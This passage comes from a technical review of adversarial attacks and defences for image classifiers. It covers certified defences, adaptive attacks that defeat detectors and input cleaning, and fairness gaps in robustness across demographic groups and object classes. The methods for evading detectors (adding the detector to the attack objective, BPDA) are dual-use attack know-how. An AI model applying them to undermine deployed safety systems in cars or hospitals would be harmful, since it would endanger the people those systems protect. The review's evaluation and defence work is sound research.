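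*LipNeXt* (2026) identifies the number of copies that smoothing needs as a major limitation. It instead develops networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, which gives a guarantee without sampling. Other researchers have tried to make smoothing faster. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports certifying one ImageNet image in 53 seconds, compared with 80 for the classical method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims a speed-up of nearly ten times.

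### Guarantees against patches

Certified patch defences assume the attacker can change pixels in any way, but only within one region of limited size. Many cover parts of the image in turn and compare the classifier's predictions. If the patch is at most 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, a grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 64 by 64 pixels and offset by 33 pixels from the next, will always include one that hides the patch completely.

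This is enough for certified detection. Suppose the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under all 36 masks. After an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it produces exactly the same picture as before, so the classifier still labels that version correctly. If the system accepts an answer only when all the masked versions agree, even an attacker who knows how the defence works can cause an alarm but not an undetected error.

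Certified recovery is a stronger guarantee because the system must also produce the correct label. One way to achieve it is to require the label to stay the same under every pair of masks, or 630 pairs in this example. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that certified detection is easier to achieve, but systems that use it often have to resort to a fallback. In a hospital, the fallback might be a radiologist, but a driverless car might have to brake for a harmless disagreement. An attacker could also trigger the fallback just to cause disruption.

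Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that earlier detection methods could not certify images that the model already misclassified, or images whose masked versions received different labels. Their method, HiCert, can certify some of these images. *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) also use masks.

The main weakness is the assumed patch size. An attacker can use a larger patch, or two patches far enough apart that no single mask hides both, as with the separate black and white stickers in the 2017 stop sign attack. Even one small patch takes up more of the image as the car approaches. When the sign is distant, a mask of 64 by 64 pixels may hide the whole sign along with the patch. If the classifier reads a cropped image of the sign, the guarantee also depends on an earlier detector, which may miss the sign.

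### Detecting and cleaning attacked images

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides most defences into three types: training the model on attacked images, using a second model to detect and reject them, and cleaning every image before classifying it. Developers can add either of the last two to an existing model without retraining it. *AutoAdvExBench* also counts more than 30 defences that passed peer review and later proved ineffective.

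Researchers had often tested these defences with attacks that ignored them, and the ultrasound filters have faced only attacks of that kind. A real attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the search:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here D is the detector's suspicion score, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The attacker now searches for an image that fools the classifier and also has a low suspicion score. This is harder than fooling the classifier alone, so the detector may still help. But a detection rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector is weak evidence of how often this search would succeed.

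Cleaning removes fine detail that may carry the attack, for example by compressing and rebuilding the image. An attacker who knows the method can compute the gradient through both the cleaning step and the classifier. If the cleaning step rounds numbers, its gradient may be zero almost everywhere, and PGD stops working. The attacker can then use a smooth approximation of the step when calculating the gradient, a technique called BPDA. If the cleaning is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions.

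Some defences only spoil the gradient, which makes a model's weaknesses harder for PGD to find but doesn't remove them. This is called gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a clear example in Hyperprior, a defence based on compression. Hyperprior did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. Other compression defences, which rebuilt more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same tests. Cleaning an image can therefore do more than hide the gradient, though a better attack might still defeat these methods.

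In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026), Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem tested a research model for finding malaria parasites in microscope images, after rounding its weights to 8-bit whole numbers so that it could run on a small device. One hypothesis was that rounding would also protect the model. The compressed model withstood one-step attacks and kept 81% accuracy under a transfer attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% under repeated steps of PGD. Testing only the first two kinds of attack would have made the model look safe.

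AutoAttack was designed to catch such failures without manual tuning. It combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), its inventors used it to retest more than 50 defended models and often found that the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In a RobustBench table from 2020, four published defences scored between 0% and 1.35%, while an undefended model scored 0%.

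The results of even a standard test depend on its settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that attacks were significantly stronger when calculated with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that results are sensitive to how researchers configure and implement the attack. A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a common sign of gradient masking, because the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well.

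AutoAttack can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence, and designing such an attack usually takes an expert. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 simplified defences written for teaching, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research. Another agent broke 21% of the real implementations, the most of any tested. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. If so, attackers would need less expertise, but developers could use the same agents to test a defence before relying on it.

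### Checks outside the model

A car or a hospital can also compare the model's answer with other evidence. There is much less research on how these checks hold up against an attacker who plans for them, so the arguments below are based mostly on how the checks work.

A second sensor helps only if it measures the thing under attack. Lidar can detect a solid object in the road when a patch hides it from the camera, so the attacker also has to defeat sensor fusion. But lidar mainly measures shape and distance, so it may detect a flat board beside the road without resolving whether the speed limit printed on it is 30 or 80.

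Software that tracks objects over time can require several detections before the car acts. In the earlier example with 20 independent moments, an appearing attack that worked 10% of the time at each moment had an 88% chance of producing at least one detection. Requiring three detections lowers the attack's chance of success to 32%, but it raises the overall success rate of a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment from 12% to 68%. An attacker who knows the rule can choose whichever attack it makes easier. As before, correlation between frames would reduce the effect.

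Map data can reveal that a permanent stop sign is missing. To defeat this check, an attacker would have to target a sign that isn't on the map, alter the map, or make the car misjudge its position so that it looks up the wrong place. A map is less useful against a false sign, since a real sign may be new or temporary. A car that ignored every sign not on its map would drive through roadworks at the wrong speed.

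A radiologist may notice what the model missed, particularly when small changes to the scan leave the disease visible. An attacker can respond by choosing borderline cases or changing what the scan shows, as with the false tumours that fooled radiologists. The radiologist may also defer to the model. Suppose a radiologist reading alone would miss 10% of the tumours that an attacked model labels normal. If the radiologist accepts the model's answer without checking in 30% of cases, the share missed rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%.

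Meyers and colleagues left separate detection models out of their tests because they interpret the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 as requiring each component to meet the standard alone. Under this reading, a check by another component could not make up for a weak classifier. Outside checks could still reduce harm, even if a developer could not rely on them when arguing that a system is safe.

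### Milliseconds and minutes

For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies of each frame would require 300,000 runs of the model every second. Using 100 copies would reduce this to 3,000 runs, but the largest radius it could guarantee at σ = 0.5 would fall from 1.60 to about 0.75. With a 0.001 risk of a false guarantee per frame, up to 108 guarantees an hour could overstate the radius. Checking 36 masks takes 1,080 runs a second for each sign, which is more realistic for a small classifier. Adversarial training has an advantage here because nearly all its extra computing is done before the car is on the road.

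The car's other advantage is that it can gather more evidence as it moves, from several sensors and many viewpoints. But it has to act on that evidence within seconds, and its fallback, sudden braking, can itself be dangerous.

A hospital can usually wait 53 or 80 seconds for one X-ray. But certifying 300 CT slices separately at 80 seconds each would take almost seven hours on the same hardware, which is too long for a patient with a suspected bleed. Portable devices such as the malaria microscope may have no more computing power to spare than a car.

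For less urgent cases, a hospital can ask for an earlier scan, another test or a second opinion. The second opinion is more useful if the radiologist records a finding before seeing the model's answer. An attacker who fools only the model then can't influence that finding, and a disagreement gives the staff a reason to check the original file.

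## How can one group be easier to attack than another, and how is that measured?

A group is easier to attack when more of its images lie close to a model's decision boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the label. Accuracy on ordinary images does not measure this. *Fairness Through Robustness*, by Vedant Nanda, Samuel Dooley and colleagues, gives a toy example in which a classifier separates blue points from green ones perfectly. Each colour includes round points and crosses, which represent the two groups. An attacker who can move any point by a fixed distance can push 70% of the round points over the boundary, but only 30% of the crosses.

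A different boundary also classifies every point correctly, but the same attacker can reach only 30% of each shape. Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal robustness. A developer who compared the two models only by accuracy, even for each shape separately, would have no reason to prefer the second one.

Whether auditors find a gap also depends on which groups they compare. The conference slides for *Fairness Through Robustness* show a classifier that leaves half of the red points and half of the blue points out of the attacker's reach, so there is no gap between the colours. But there is a gap between the shapes, because two thirds of the circles are out of reach and only one third of the X's are.

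### Three ways to express the gap

Nanda and colleagues draw a curve for each group P. Let d(x) be the distance from image x to the decision boundary, and let τ be the attacker's budget, written ε in earlier formulas. Then:

I_P(τ) = (images in P that the model gets right and that have d(x) > τ) / (all images in P)

When τ is zero, this is the group's ordinary accuracy. At a larger budget, it is the group's robust accuracy against a perfect attack. A second measure compares the group with everyone else, but counts only images that the model gets right before the attack:

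RB(P, τ) = | share of correctly classified images in P with d(x) > τ − the same share outside P |

The vertical bars remove the sign, so RB gives the size of the gap but not which side is worse off. I_P combines accuracy with robustness, while RB leaves accuracy out, and the choice can reverse a verdict. Here is an invented example with two groups of 100 images:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
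| Right before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Right and out of the attacker's reach | 54 | 42 |
| I_P(τ) | 54% | 42% |
| Share used in RB | 60% | 70% |

Group B is less robust by the first measure, and group A is less robust by the second. People in group B are less likely to get a correct answer under attack because the model already made more mistakes about them. An attacker who starts from images that the model gets right will succeed more often against group A. I_P is the measure to use for how many people receive a wrong answer, while the shares behind RB show what the attack adds. Publishing each group's ordinary accuracy alongside either measure lets readers work out the other.

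Both measures change with τ. To summarise all budgets in one number, Nanda and colleagues use the area under the curve:

σ(P) = (area under I_P − average area for the other groups) / average area for the other groups

A negative σ(P) marks a less robust group. A value of −0.2, for example, means that the group's area is 20% smaller than the average for the others. This σ is unrelated to the one that denotes the noise level in randomised smoothing. The published formula adds up the other groups' curves instead of averaging them, which would make most groups look less robust when there are many groups. But a caption in the paper describes the same kind of sum as a mean, so the sum in the formula is presumably meant to be an average.

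The area has a simple meaning. Each correctly classified image counts towards the curve until τ reaches its distance, so it adds that distance to the total, and a misclassified image adds nothing. It follows that

area under I_P = accuracy on P × average distance of the correctly classified images in P

A low σ(P) can therefore come from low accuracy, short distances or both.

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise levels from 0.12 to 3.00 and averaged their certified radii in two ways. Among correctly classified images, the average radius rose steadily with the noise, from 0.34 to 1.80. When they counted every misclassified image as zero, the average rose from 0.28 to 0.51 and then fell to 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by 1.80 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so the classifier with the largest average radius on correctly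 classified images was wrong about most images.

A third kind of measure compares how often the model makes a given prediction for each group. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models on 45,222 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, without giving the models the person's sex. Before the attack, the share of people predicted to be high earners was about 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. An attack that altered six numerical entries, such as age and weekly hours, widened the difference to about 24 points.

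But a model can make positive predictions for equal shares of two groups while its error rates differ greatly between them. Suppose that half of each group are high earners. In one group, the model identifies 80% of the high earners and never mislabels a low earner. In the other, it labels 80% of the low earners as high earners and misses every actual high earner. It predicts high earnings for 40% of each group, but all of those predictions are wrong in the second group. Rivas and Frank prove that the shares can be equal whatever the difference between the groups in how often the model identifies high earners. They conclude that no single measure can replace a list of each group's error rates.

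### Estimating a distance nobody can compute

Every measure based on distance needs a value for d(x). In multinomial logistic regression, a linear model with several categories, the ℓ2 distance is exact. Let s be the score and w the weight vector for each category, and let y be the correct category. For a correctly classified image:

d(x) = the minimum of (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖ over all other categories j

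An auditor can only estimate the distance for a deep network. Mohapatra and colleagues cite a proof that finding the largest safe radius around an input is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

Nanda and colleagues took upper bounds from two attacks, DeepFool and a method by Carlini and Wagner, both of which search for a small ℓ2 change. An attack that works better on one group can create a false gap. Suppose the true distance is 0.50 for every image in two groups, but the attack finds changes of 0.55 in the first and 0.80 in the second. The second group looks 45% more robust, although an attacker with a better method would find no difference.

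Nanda and colleagues used the certified radius from randomised smoothing as a lower bound. But that radius applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary differs from the original model's. The radius also depends on the shape of the region around the image. For example, a model might have a single input and two categories, one covering a narrow band with boundaries at distance a on either side of its centre, and the other covering everything outside.

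An input at the centre of the band, which is 2a wide, is as far from the boundary as an input that lies a distance a outside the band. If the noise has a standard deviation of a, the outer input keeps its label in 84% of noisy copies and has a certified radius of about a. The central input keeps its label in only 68%, because noise in either direction can carry it out of the band, and its certified radius is about 0.47a. If the standard deviation exceeds 1.48a, the smoothed classifier misclassifies even the centre of the band.

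Smoothing also affects some classes of real images more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier smoothed with noise of 0.12 recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars. With noise of 1.00, another classifier recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Both were trained on noisy images. Without such training, noise of 0.50 reduced accuracy to zero on more than three quarters of the classes, while accuracy on one class remained at 98%. A gap in certified radius between classes may therefore result partly from the smoothing.

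### How well the estimates agree

To test their estimates, Nanda and colleagues trained multinomial logistic regression, a model with a known boundary, on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 with both its 100 categories and its 20 broader ones, and on two collections of faces, UTKFace and Adience. They then checked whether each method gave σ(P) the correct sign, meaning that it correctly identified a group as more or less robust than the others. Each attack matched the exact calculation for 125 of 151 groups (83%), and smoothing matched it for 101 (67%). Random guessing would match about half.

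This is weaker evidence about demographic groups than it looks. Only eight of the 151 groups are defined by gender or race, so either attack could have been wrong about all eight and still scored 83%. The others are 130 object classes from CIFAR and the 13 age brackets that the face models had to predict.

The estimated gap can also have the correct sign but the wrong size. DeepFool's values of σ(P) differed from the exact ones by 0.17 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. An error of that size could easily make a slightly more robust group look less robust.

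This check can't be repeated on a deep network because the exact distances are unknown, so Nanda and colleagues could only compare the methods with each other. Across five networks, the two attacks agreed on the sign in 708 of 755 cases, or 94%. This consistency is reassuring, but both attacks follow gradients, so they could make the same mistake. Smoothing agreed with the attacks in 73% to 83% of cases on the face datasets but only 54% on CIFAR-100, which is close to chance. Nanda and colleagues warn against giving this comparison much weight, since smoothing alters the model before measuring it.

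### Gaps between groups of faces

UTKFace contains about 23,700 faces labeled by age, gender and race, and Adience contains about 17,450 labeled by age and gender. The models classified each face into one of five age brackets for UTKFace and one of eight for Adience. Nanda and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet, all pre-trained on ImageNet. They also tested a simpler network for each dataset, trained from scratch.

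On UTKFace, faces labelled Black and faces of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust in every fully trained model. Faces labelled Asian and faces of children up to 15 were more robust in every model. The results for ages 15 to 25 and over 60 varied from model to model. Even where a gap had the same direction in every model, its size could differ greatly. On Adience, robustness hardly differed by gender. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the data and the model each cause part of the gap.

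The UTKFace models predicted the right age bracket for only 66% to 71% of test images, and the Adience models for 46% to 51%. Because σ(P) includes accuracy, a group can get a low value just because the model often misjudges its members' ages. Nanda and colleagues publish one accuracy figure for each model and dataset, not one for each group, so readers can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of vulnerability to attack for faces labelled Black.

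Differences in age could also produce an apparent gap by race. Suppose that 80% of children's faces and 40% of the faces of people aged 40 to 60 are out of the attacker's reach, regardless of race. A racial group made up of 70% children and 30% older people would have 68% of its faces out of reach, while a group with the opposite proportions would have 52%. Comparing people of different races within the same age bracket would rule this out.

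Pre-training seemed to contribute to the gaps. After one pass through the training images, the network trained from scratch on UTKFace showed almost no gap between groups, while the pre-trained networks already showed gaps. Many of these early gaps lasted. Across all five datasets, DeepFool's estimate had the same sign after the first pass as at the end of training in 637 of 755 cases. Nanda and colleagues infer that models carry over gaps from the images used in pre-training.

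That inference is plausible but uncertain. After one pass, the predictions of the network trained from scratch were still close to chance, so an attack could disrupt little in any group. The pre-trained networks had learned much more about faces by then, and some of their gaps could have come from UTKFace itself. By the end of training, the gaps for faces labelled Black and for ages 40 to 60 also appeared in the network without pre-training, so pre-training can't be their only cause.

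Nanda and colleagues call predicting age from a face a flawed task with many ethical concerns, and they describe the race and gender labels as reductive. They used these datasets to show that robustness gaps can exist. Their results don't show how large the gaps would be in a model with a more useful task.

They also tried to remove the gap by adding it to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + α × estimated RB(P, τ)

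The weight α sets how strongly training penalizes the gap. To make the calculation fast enough, they treated the network as linear near each image and estimated its distance to the boundary as the score divided by the length of the score's gradient. Training with the added term reduced the gap, but the conference slides describe the outcome as "more equal, but less robust". The term rewards any reduction in the gap, and a model can achieve that by moving the safer group closer to the boundary.

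Attempts to equalise ordinary accuracy can have a similar effect. The review *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes research by Tran and colleagues in which fairness methods reduced the average distance to the boundary. According to the review, giving an underrepresented group more influence in training can make that group easier to attack.

### Commercial face services

A few researchers have tested products instead of research models, mostly with simple changes to the image. *Two-Face* (2021) reports tests of face services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs with two kinds of filter. The filter that added colour noise increased the largest accuracy gap between demographic groups by more than half for every service. Face++ and Microsoft made more errors on Black and Indian faces, while Amazon did worst on East Asian and Southeast Asian men. An attacker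 could find more damaging changes than these filters, so the figures do not measure adversarial robustness.

Dooley (2023) later applied the same idea to natural disturbance. *Expanding Robustness in Responsible AI for Novel Bias Mitigation* describes a test of commercial and academic face detectors on more than five million images with 15 types of computer-generated corruption. Dooley treated each detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer. This measures how much the corruption changes the result, even if the detector was wrong to begin with, and so separates robustness from accuracy much as RB does. The test showed differences between demographic groups, though again it involved no attacker.

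### Age and gender together

Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can miss people who are worse off because of a combination of characteristics. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) divided the 202,599 celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset into young men, young women, old men and old women. They attacked variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers, called its encoding, and then rebuild the image from it.

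An autoencoder assigns no label, so there is no decision boundary and no d(x). The attacker instead looks for the change, within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, that moves the encoding furthest. The damage is the difference between the two rebuilt images:

Δ = ‖rebuilt(x + δ) − rebuilt(x)‖

The damage was greater for images of old people than for images of young people, and greater for images of women than for images of men. CelebA has fewer old people than young people but more women than men, so group size can't be the only cause. The damage was greatest for old women, the smallest of the four groups formed by combining age and gender.

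The researchers also varied β, a setting that controls how strongly training pushes the encodings towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. Increasing β from 1 to 5 reduced the damage in all four groups, but old women were still the least robust. At β = 10 the improvement disappeared.

They then gave the rebuilt images to a separate classifier that predicted gender. The table shows how many of the 60 images in each group the classifier got right.

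| Group | β = 1, no attack | β = 1, attacked | β = 5, no attack | β = 5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 57 | 38 | 56 | 49 |
| Old men | 59 | 47 | 59 | 49 |
| Young women | 59 | 44 | 58 | 56 |
| Old women | 52 | 35 | 54 | 47 |

Accuracy was lowest for old women in every column, but the attack did not add the most errors for them. At β = 1 it added 19 errors for young men and 17 for old women, and at β = 5 it added ten for old men and seven for old women. As with I_P and RB, which group seems easiest to attack depends on whether one counts all the final errors or only those the attack added. A classifier that predicted age gave clearer evidence that old women were easier to attack. At β = 5 the attack added eight errors for old women and no more than two for any other group.

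Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest a reason. When they plotted the encodings, the most badly damaged images often lay at the edge of their own group or among images of other groups. In the examples they examined, the attack moved an old woman's encoding in among those of young women, and the rebuilt face looked younger. If her encoding had been surrounded by those of other old women, a shift of the same size would probably still have produced an old woman's face.

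With 60 images per group, a difference of two or three images means little. The images also came from the training set, and the attack had to change them visibly because autoencoders are harder to disrupt than classifiers. The study is therefore better evidence that such gaps exist than of how large they would be for a subtle attack on new photographs.

### When the person in the picture is the attacker

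In all these tests a robust group is better protected. But robustness can work against people who alter their own photographs to avoid face recognition, because a model that resists the changes will still identify them. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Rosenberg and others, who found that photographs of people from minority groups needed larger changes to achieve the same concealment. Those groups were more robust by the measures above, so they had to accept a more visible alteration to get the same privacy.

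Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues compared seven ways of concealing a face, from coarse pixels to computer-generated replacements, in more than 500 experiments. Their most evenly balanced dataset had 2,500 photographs for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Groups that face recognition identified less reliably were not always easier to conceal. Black men usually had high bias scores in both recognition and concealment.

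The results depended more on the concealment and recognition methods than on the dataset, but the balanced dataset gave results inconsistent with the others. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues attribute this to its lower image quality. A comparison using equal numbers of photographs is still unfair if the images are too poor to represent how the systems normally perform.

Several methods also failed to produce any concealed image for many photographs, especially those of Asian women and Black men, because the software must detect a face before it can alter it. A success rate calculated only from the finished images would leave these people out. The researchers separately report the share of photographs that each method could process.

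*FIDA* (2026), a newer audit, describes a backdoor in a face model that an attacker triggers with a feature such as glasses, lip colour or facial hair. On UTKFace, the attack's success varied somewhat between the five race groups. Because these features also occur naturally, some people could trigger the backdoor by accident, and this would happen more often in groups where the feature is common. The experiment did not measure how often.

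## Does training for robustness protect every group equally?

Adversarial training protects some kinds of objects much better than others, even when the training data contain equal numbers of each. It is less certain that adversarial training also protects groups of people unequally, because most of the research uses photographs of animals and vehicles. Several methods narrow the gap, but some do so mainly by reducing protection for the better-protected groups.

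### Cars and cats

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so no class is rare. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on this dataset to withstand PGD attacks and tested it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network correctly classified 93% of unaltered automobile images and 67% of attacked ones. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%.

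They also published a comparison of four classes before and after adversarial training, with slightly different figures. The table shows each class's accuracy.

| Images and training | Car | Ship | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, ordinary training | 98.2% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| Unaltered, adversarial training | 93.9% | 93.6% | 73.1% | 65.2% |
| Attacked, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
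| Attacked, adversarial training | 65.7% | 59.2% | 33.6% | 17.3% |

No class had any protection before adversarial training, so the training did not make cats less robust. But cats gained the least robustness and lost the most accuracy on ordinary images. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile for cars once more than about 6% of car images are attacked, but for cats the threshold is about 58%.

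### Why the harder class pays more

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with two classes whose images vary by different amounts. In a simplified version, each image is a single number. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns every image above some threshold to the hard class, and an attacker can move any image by 0.5.

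The threshold with the fewest ordinary errors is −0.34. Adversarial training selects the threshold with the fewest errors after the attack. The attacker pushes every image towards the other class, which is equivalent to moving each class centre 0.5 closer to zero. Images near the old threshold now come mostly from the compact, easy class, so the best threshold moves towards the hard class, to −0.08. The table shows the percentage of errors in each class.

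| Threshold | Easy, unaltered | Hard, unaltered | Easy, attacked | Hard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary training) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| −0.08 (adversarial training) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 7.8% | 21.5% |

The average error under attack falls from 15.1% to 14.6% only because the easy class improves more than the hard class worsens. Xu and colleagues prove that adversarial training also lowers the easy class's ordinary error and raises the hard class's whenever one class is more spread out than the other and the attack budget is too small to make the two class centres meet.

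The example doesn't fully match the real network. In the example, the easy class becomes more accurate on unaltered images, but the network's accuracy on cars fell. The hard class in the example also becomes less robust, whereas the network's robust accuracy on cats rose from 0% to 17%. A deep network's boundary can change shape as well as move, unlike the threshold in the example, which can only move.

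A real class seems to be hard mainly because it resembles other classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that different architectures tended to do badly on the same classes. Every pair of networks they compared on CIFAR-10 scored above 0.93 for similarity, where 1 means an identical pattern of strong and weak classes. Changing the training settings made little difference. They conclude that the cause lies in the images, since networks often mistook cats and dogs for each other. On CIFAR-100, a network confused different kinds of people with each other but almost never with reptiles.

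Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found a similar pattern under attack. Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats, and its errors were concentrated among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs.

In their 2020 papers, Xu and colleagues call the gap after ordinary training negligible, while Benz and colleagues report clear differences that adversarial training tended to increase. The figures above for cars and cats, 98.2% and 88.7%, support Benz and colleagues.

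Benz and colleagues also tested an ordinary network on images with frost, fog, blur and other natural damage. Cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were the weakest under most kinds of natural damage. A developer who tested only for bad weather could therefore try to strengthen the wrong class against attacks.

### A larger budget can widen the gap

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. They then attacked each one with FGSM at 16/255. These are the robust accuracies for one architecture:

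| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

A developer who looked only at average robustness would choose the largest budget, which gave cats and deer the least protection. The real network shows the same tradeoff as the simplified example, in which raising the average makes the hard class less robust.

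Ma and colleagues measure the gap by the variance of robust accuracy across classes, which roughly tripled between the smallest and largest budgets. But variance is necessarily small when every class is close to 0%. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) instead divides the standard deviation by the average. By that measure, the gap in Ma and colleagues' FGSM test still grew, from 0.39 to 0.48. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it shrank from 0.79 to 0.52, because average robust accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23.9%. Whether a larger budget is less fair can therefore depend on whether the gap is measured in absolute or relative terms.

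### Object classes are not groups of people

All the groups so far are object classes, so none of these results shows that adversarial training protects people of one race, sex or age less than others, though it is easy to read them that way. *FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study of how natural image damage affects demographic groups, cites Xu and colleagues as evidence that adversarially trained models are often more biased against minority groups, but Xu and colleagues tested animals, vehicles and house numbers.

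In CIFAR-10, the groups are the classes the model predicts, so an attack can succeed by making the model label a cat as a dog. Two groups of pedestrians share the same correct label, "pedestrian", so confusing one group with the other would do no harm. The result would apply to pedestrians only if one group's images were harder to distinguish from the background or from other objects, which might happen if they varied more or had less contrast.

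There would also have to be a conflict between the groups, so that moving the decision boundary to protect one left the other more exposed. A large network might avoid this by changing the boundary only near one group's images. Testing for the effect requires images labelled by demographic group and a comparison of each group's robustness before and after adversarial training.

Rivas and Frank compared men and women using census records instead of images. In their linear model, adversarial training hardly changed the 19-point difference in predicted high earnings on unaltered records. Under attack, this difference grew by 0.7 points with adversarial training and by 4.9 points without it, so by this measure adversarial training made the outcome more equal.

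On another measure, however, adversarial training widened the gap between men and women. On unaltered records, the undefended model correctly identified high earners 12.2 percentage points more often among men than among women, and the adversarially trained model did so 17.3 points more often. This increase is weak evidence of harm to women, because there were only three runs and the difference varied between them by several points.

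### When fairness makes attacks easier

Equalising ordinary errors can also reduce robustness. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied a common fairness method that adds a penalty whenever a group's loss differs from the average:

total loss = average loss + λ × the sum over all groups of | group's loss − average loss |

The weight λ sets how strongly training enforces equality. In the two-class example, a threshold of −0.67 gives both classes the same ordinary error, 9.1%. That threshold is closer to the centre of the easy class, where images are concentrated. An attack raises the error to 20.2% for the easy class and 13.9% for the hard class. The average error under attack is 17.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary threshold.

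The hard class is better off than before, with or without an attack, but the class that used to be safer is worse off. Tran and colleagues prove that in examples of this kind, within limits on the budget and the difference in spread, equalising errors and adversarial training move the threshold in opposite directions. Of all the thresholds between the two centres, the fair one is also the closest to the images on average.

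Tran and colleagues then tested deep networks on faces from UTKFace. As λ increased, error rates became more equal, but the total number of errors rose and the average distance to the boundary fell. Errors caused by attacks on images the model had classified correctly were up to 9% more common than in the ordinary model. They estimated distance from the difference between the model's two highest output probabilities, which measures confidence and may not match the true distance.

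This experiment grouped people by ethnicity or age bracket, but these groups were again the classes the networks had to predict. It therefore can't show whether pedestrian detectors or diagnostic models, which predict something other than a person's group, would have the same problem.

Tran and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Ordinary losses grow without limit as an image gets further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme images in a spread-out group can pull the boundary a long way. The ramp loss stops at 1:

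loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − y · f(x)))

Here y is the correct class, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the model's score. With this limit, fair classifiers had lower robust error than those trained with the usual losses.

### Weights, budgets and the worst class

The simplest remedy gives weak classes more weight in the training loss. *To be Robust or to be Fair* separates a class's robust error into two parts:

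robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right until someone attacks them. After each round of training, the software measures both parts of the error for every class and adds weight to any part that exceeds the average by more than a set margin.

More weight did not solve the problem alone. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight on boundary errors for deer, these errors became less common, but ordinary errors on deer became more common. They therefore also gave each class its own training budget, updated like this:

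new εᵢ = old εᵢ × exp( α × (boundary errorᵢ − τ) )

Here τ is the boundary error the developer will tolerate, and α controls how quickly the budget changes. They capped every budget at 16/255, twice the size of the test attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as accuracies.

| Training | Unaltered, average | Unaltered, worst class | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
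| Standard adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| Class weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Class budgets | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

With both changes, robust accuracy rose by 13.2 percentage points for the worst class, and the average rose too. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 points, though it improved on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Some of the gain in average robustness probably comes from training against larger changes to the images than the test used, which standard adversarial training could also do. Xu and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD, so a stronger attack might reduce these figures.

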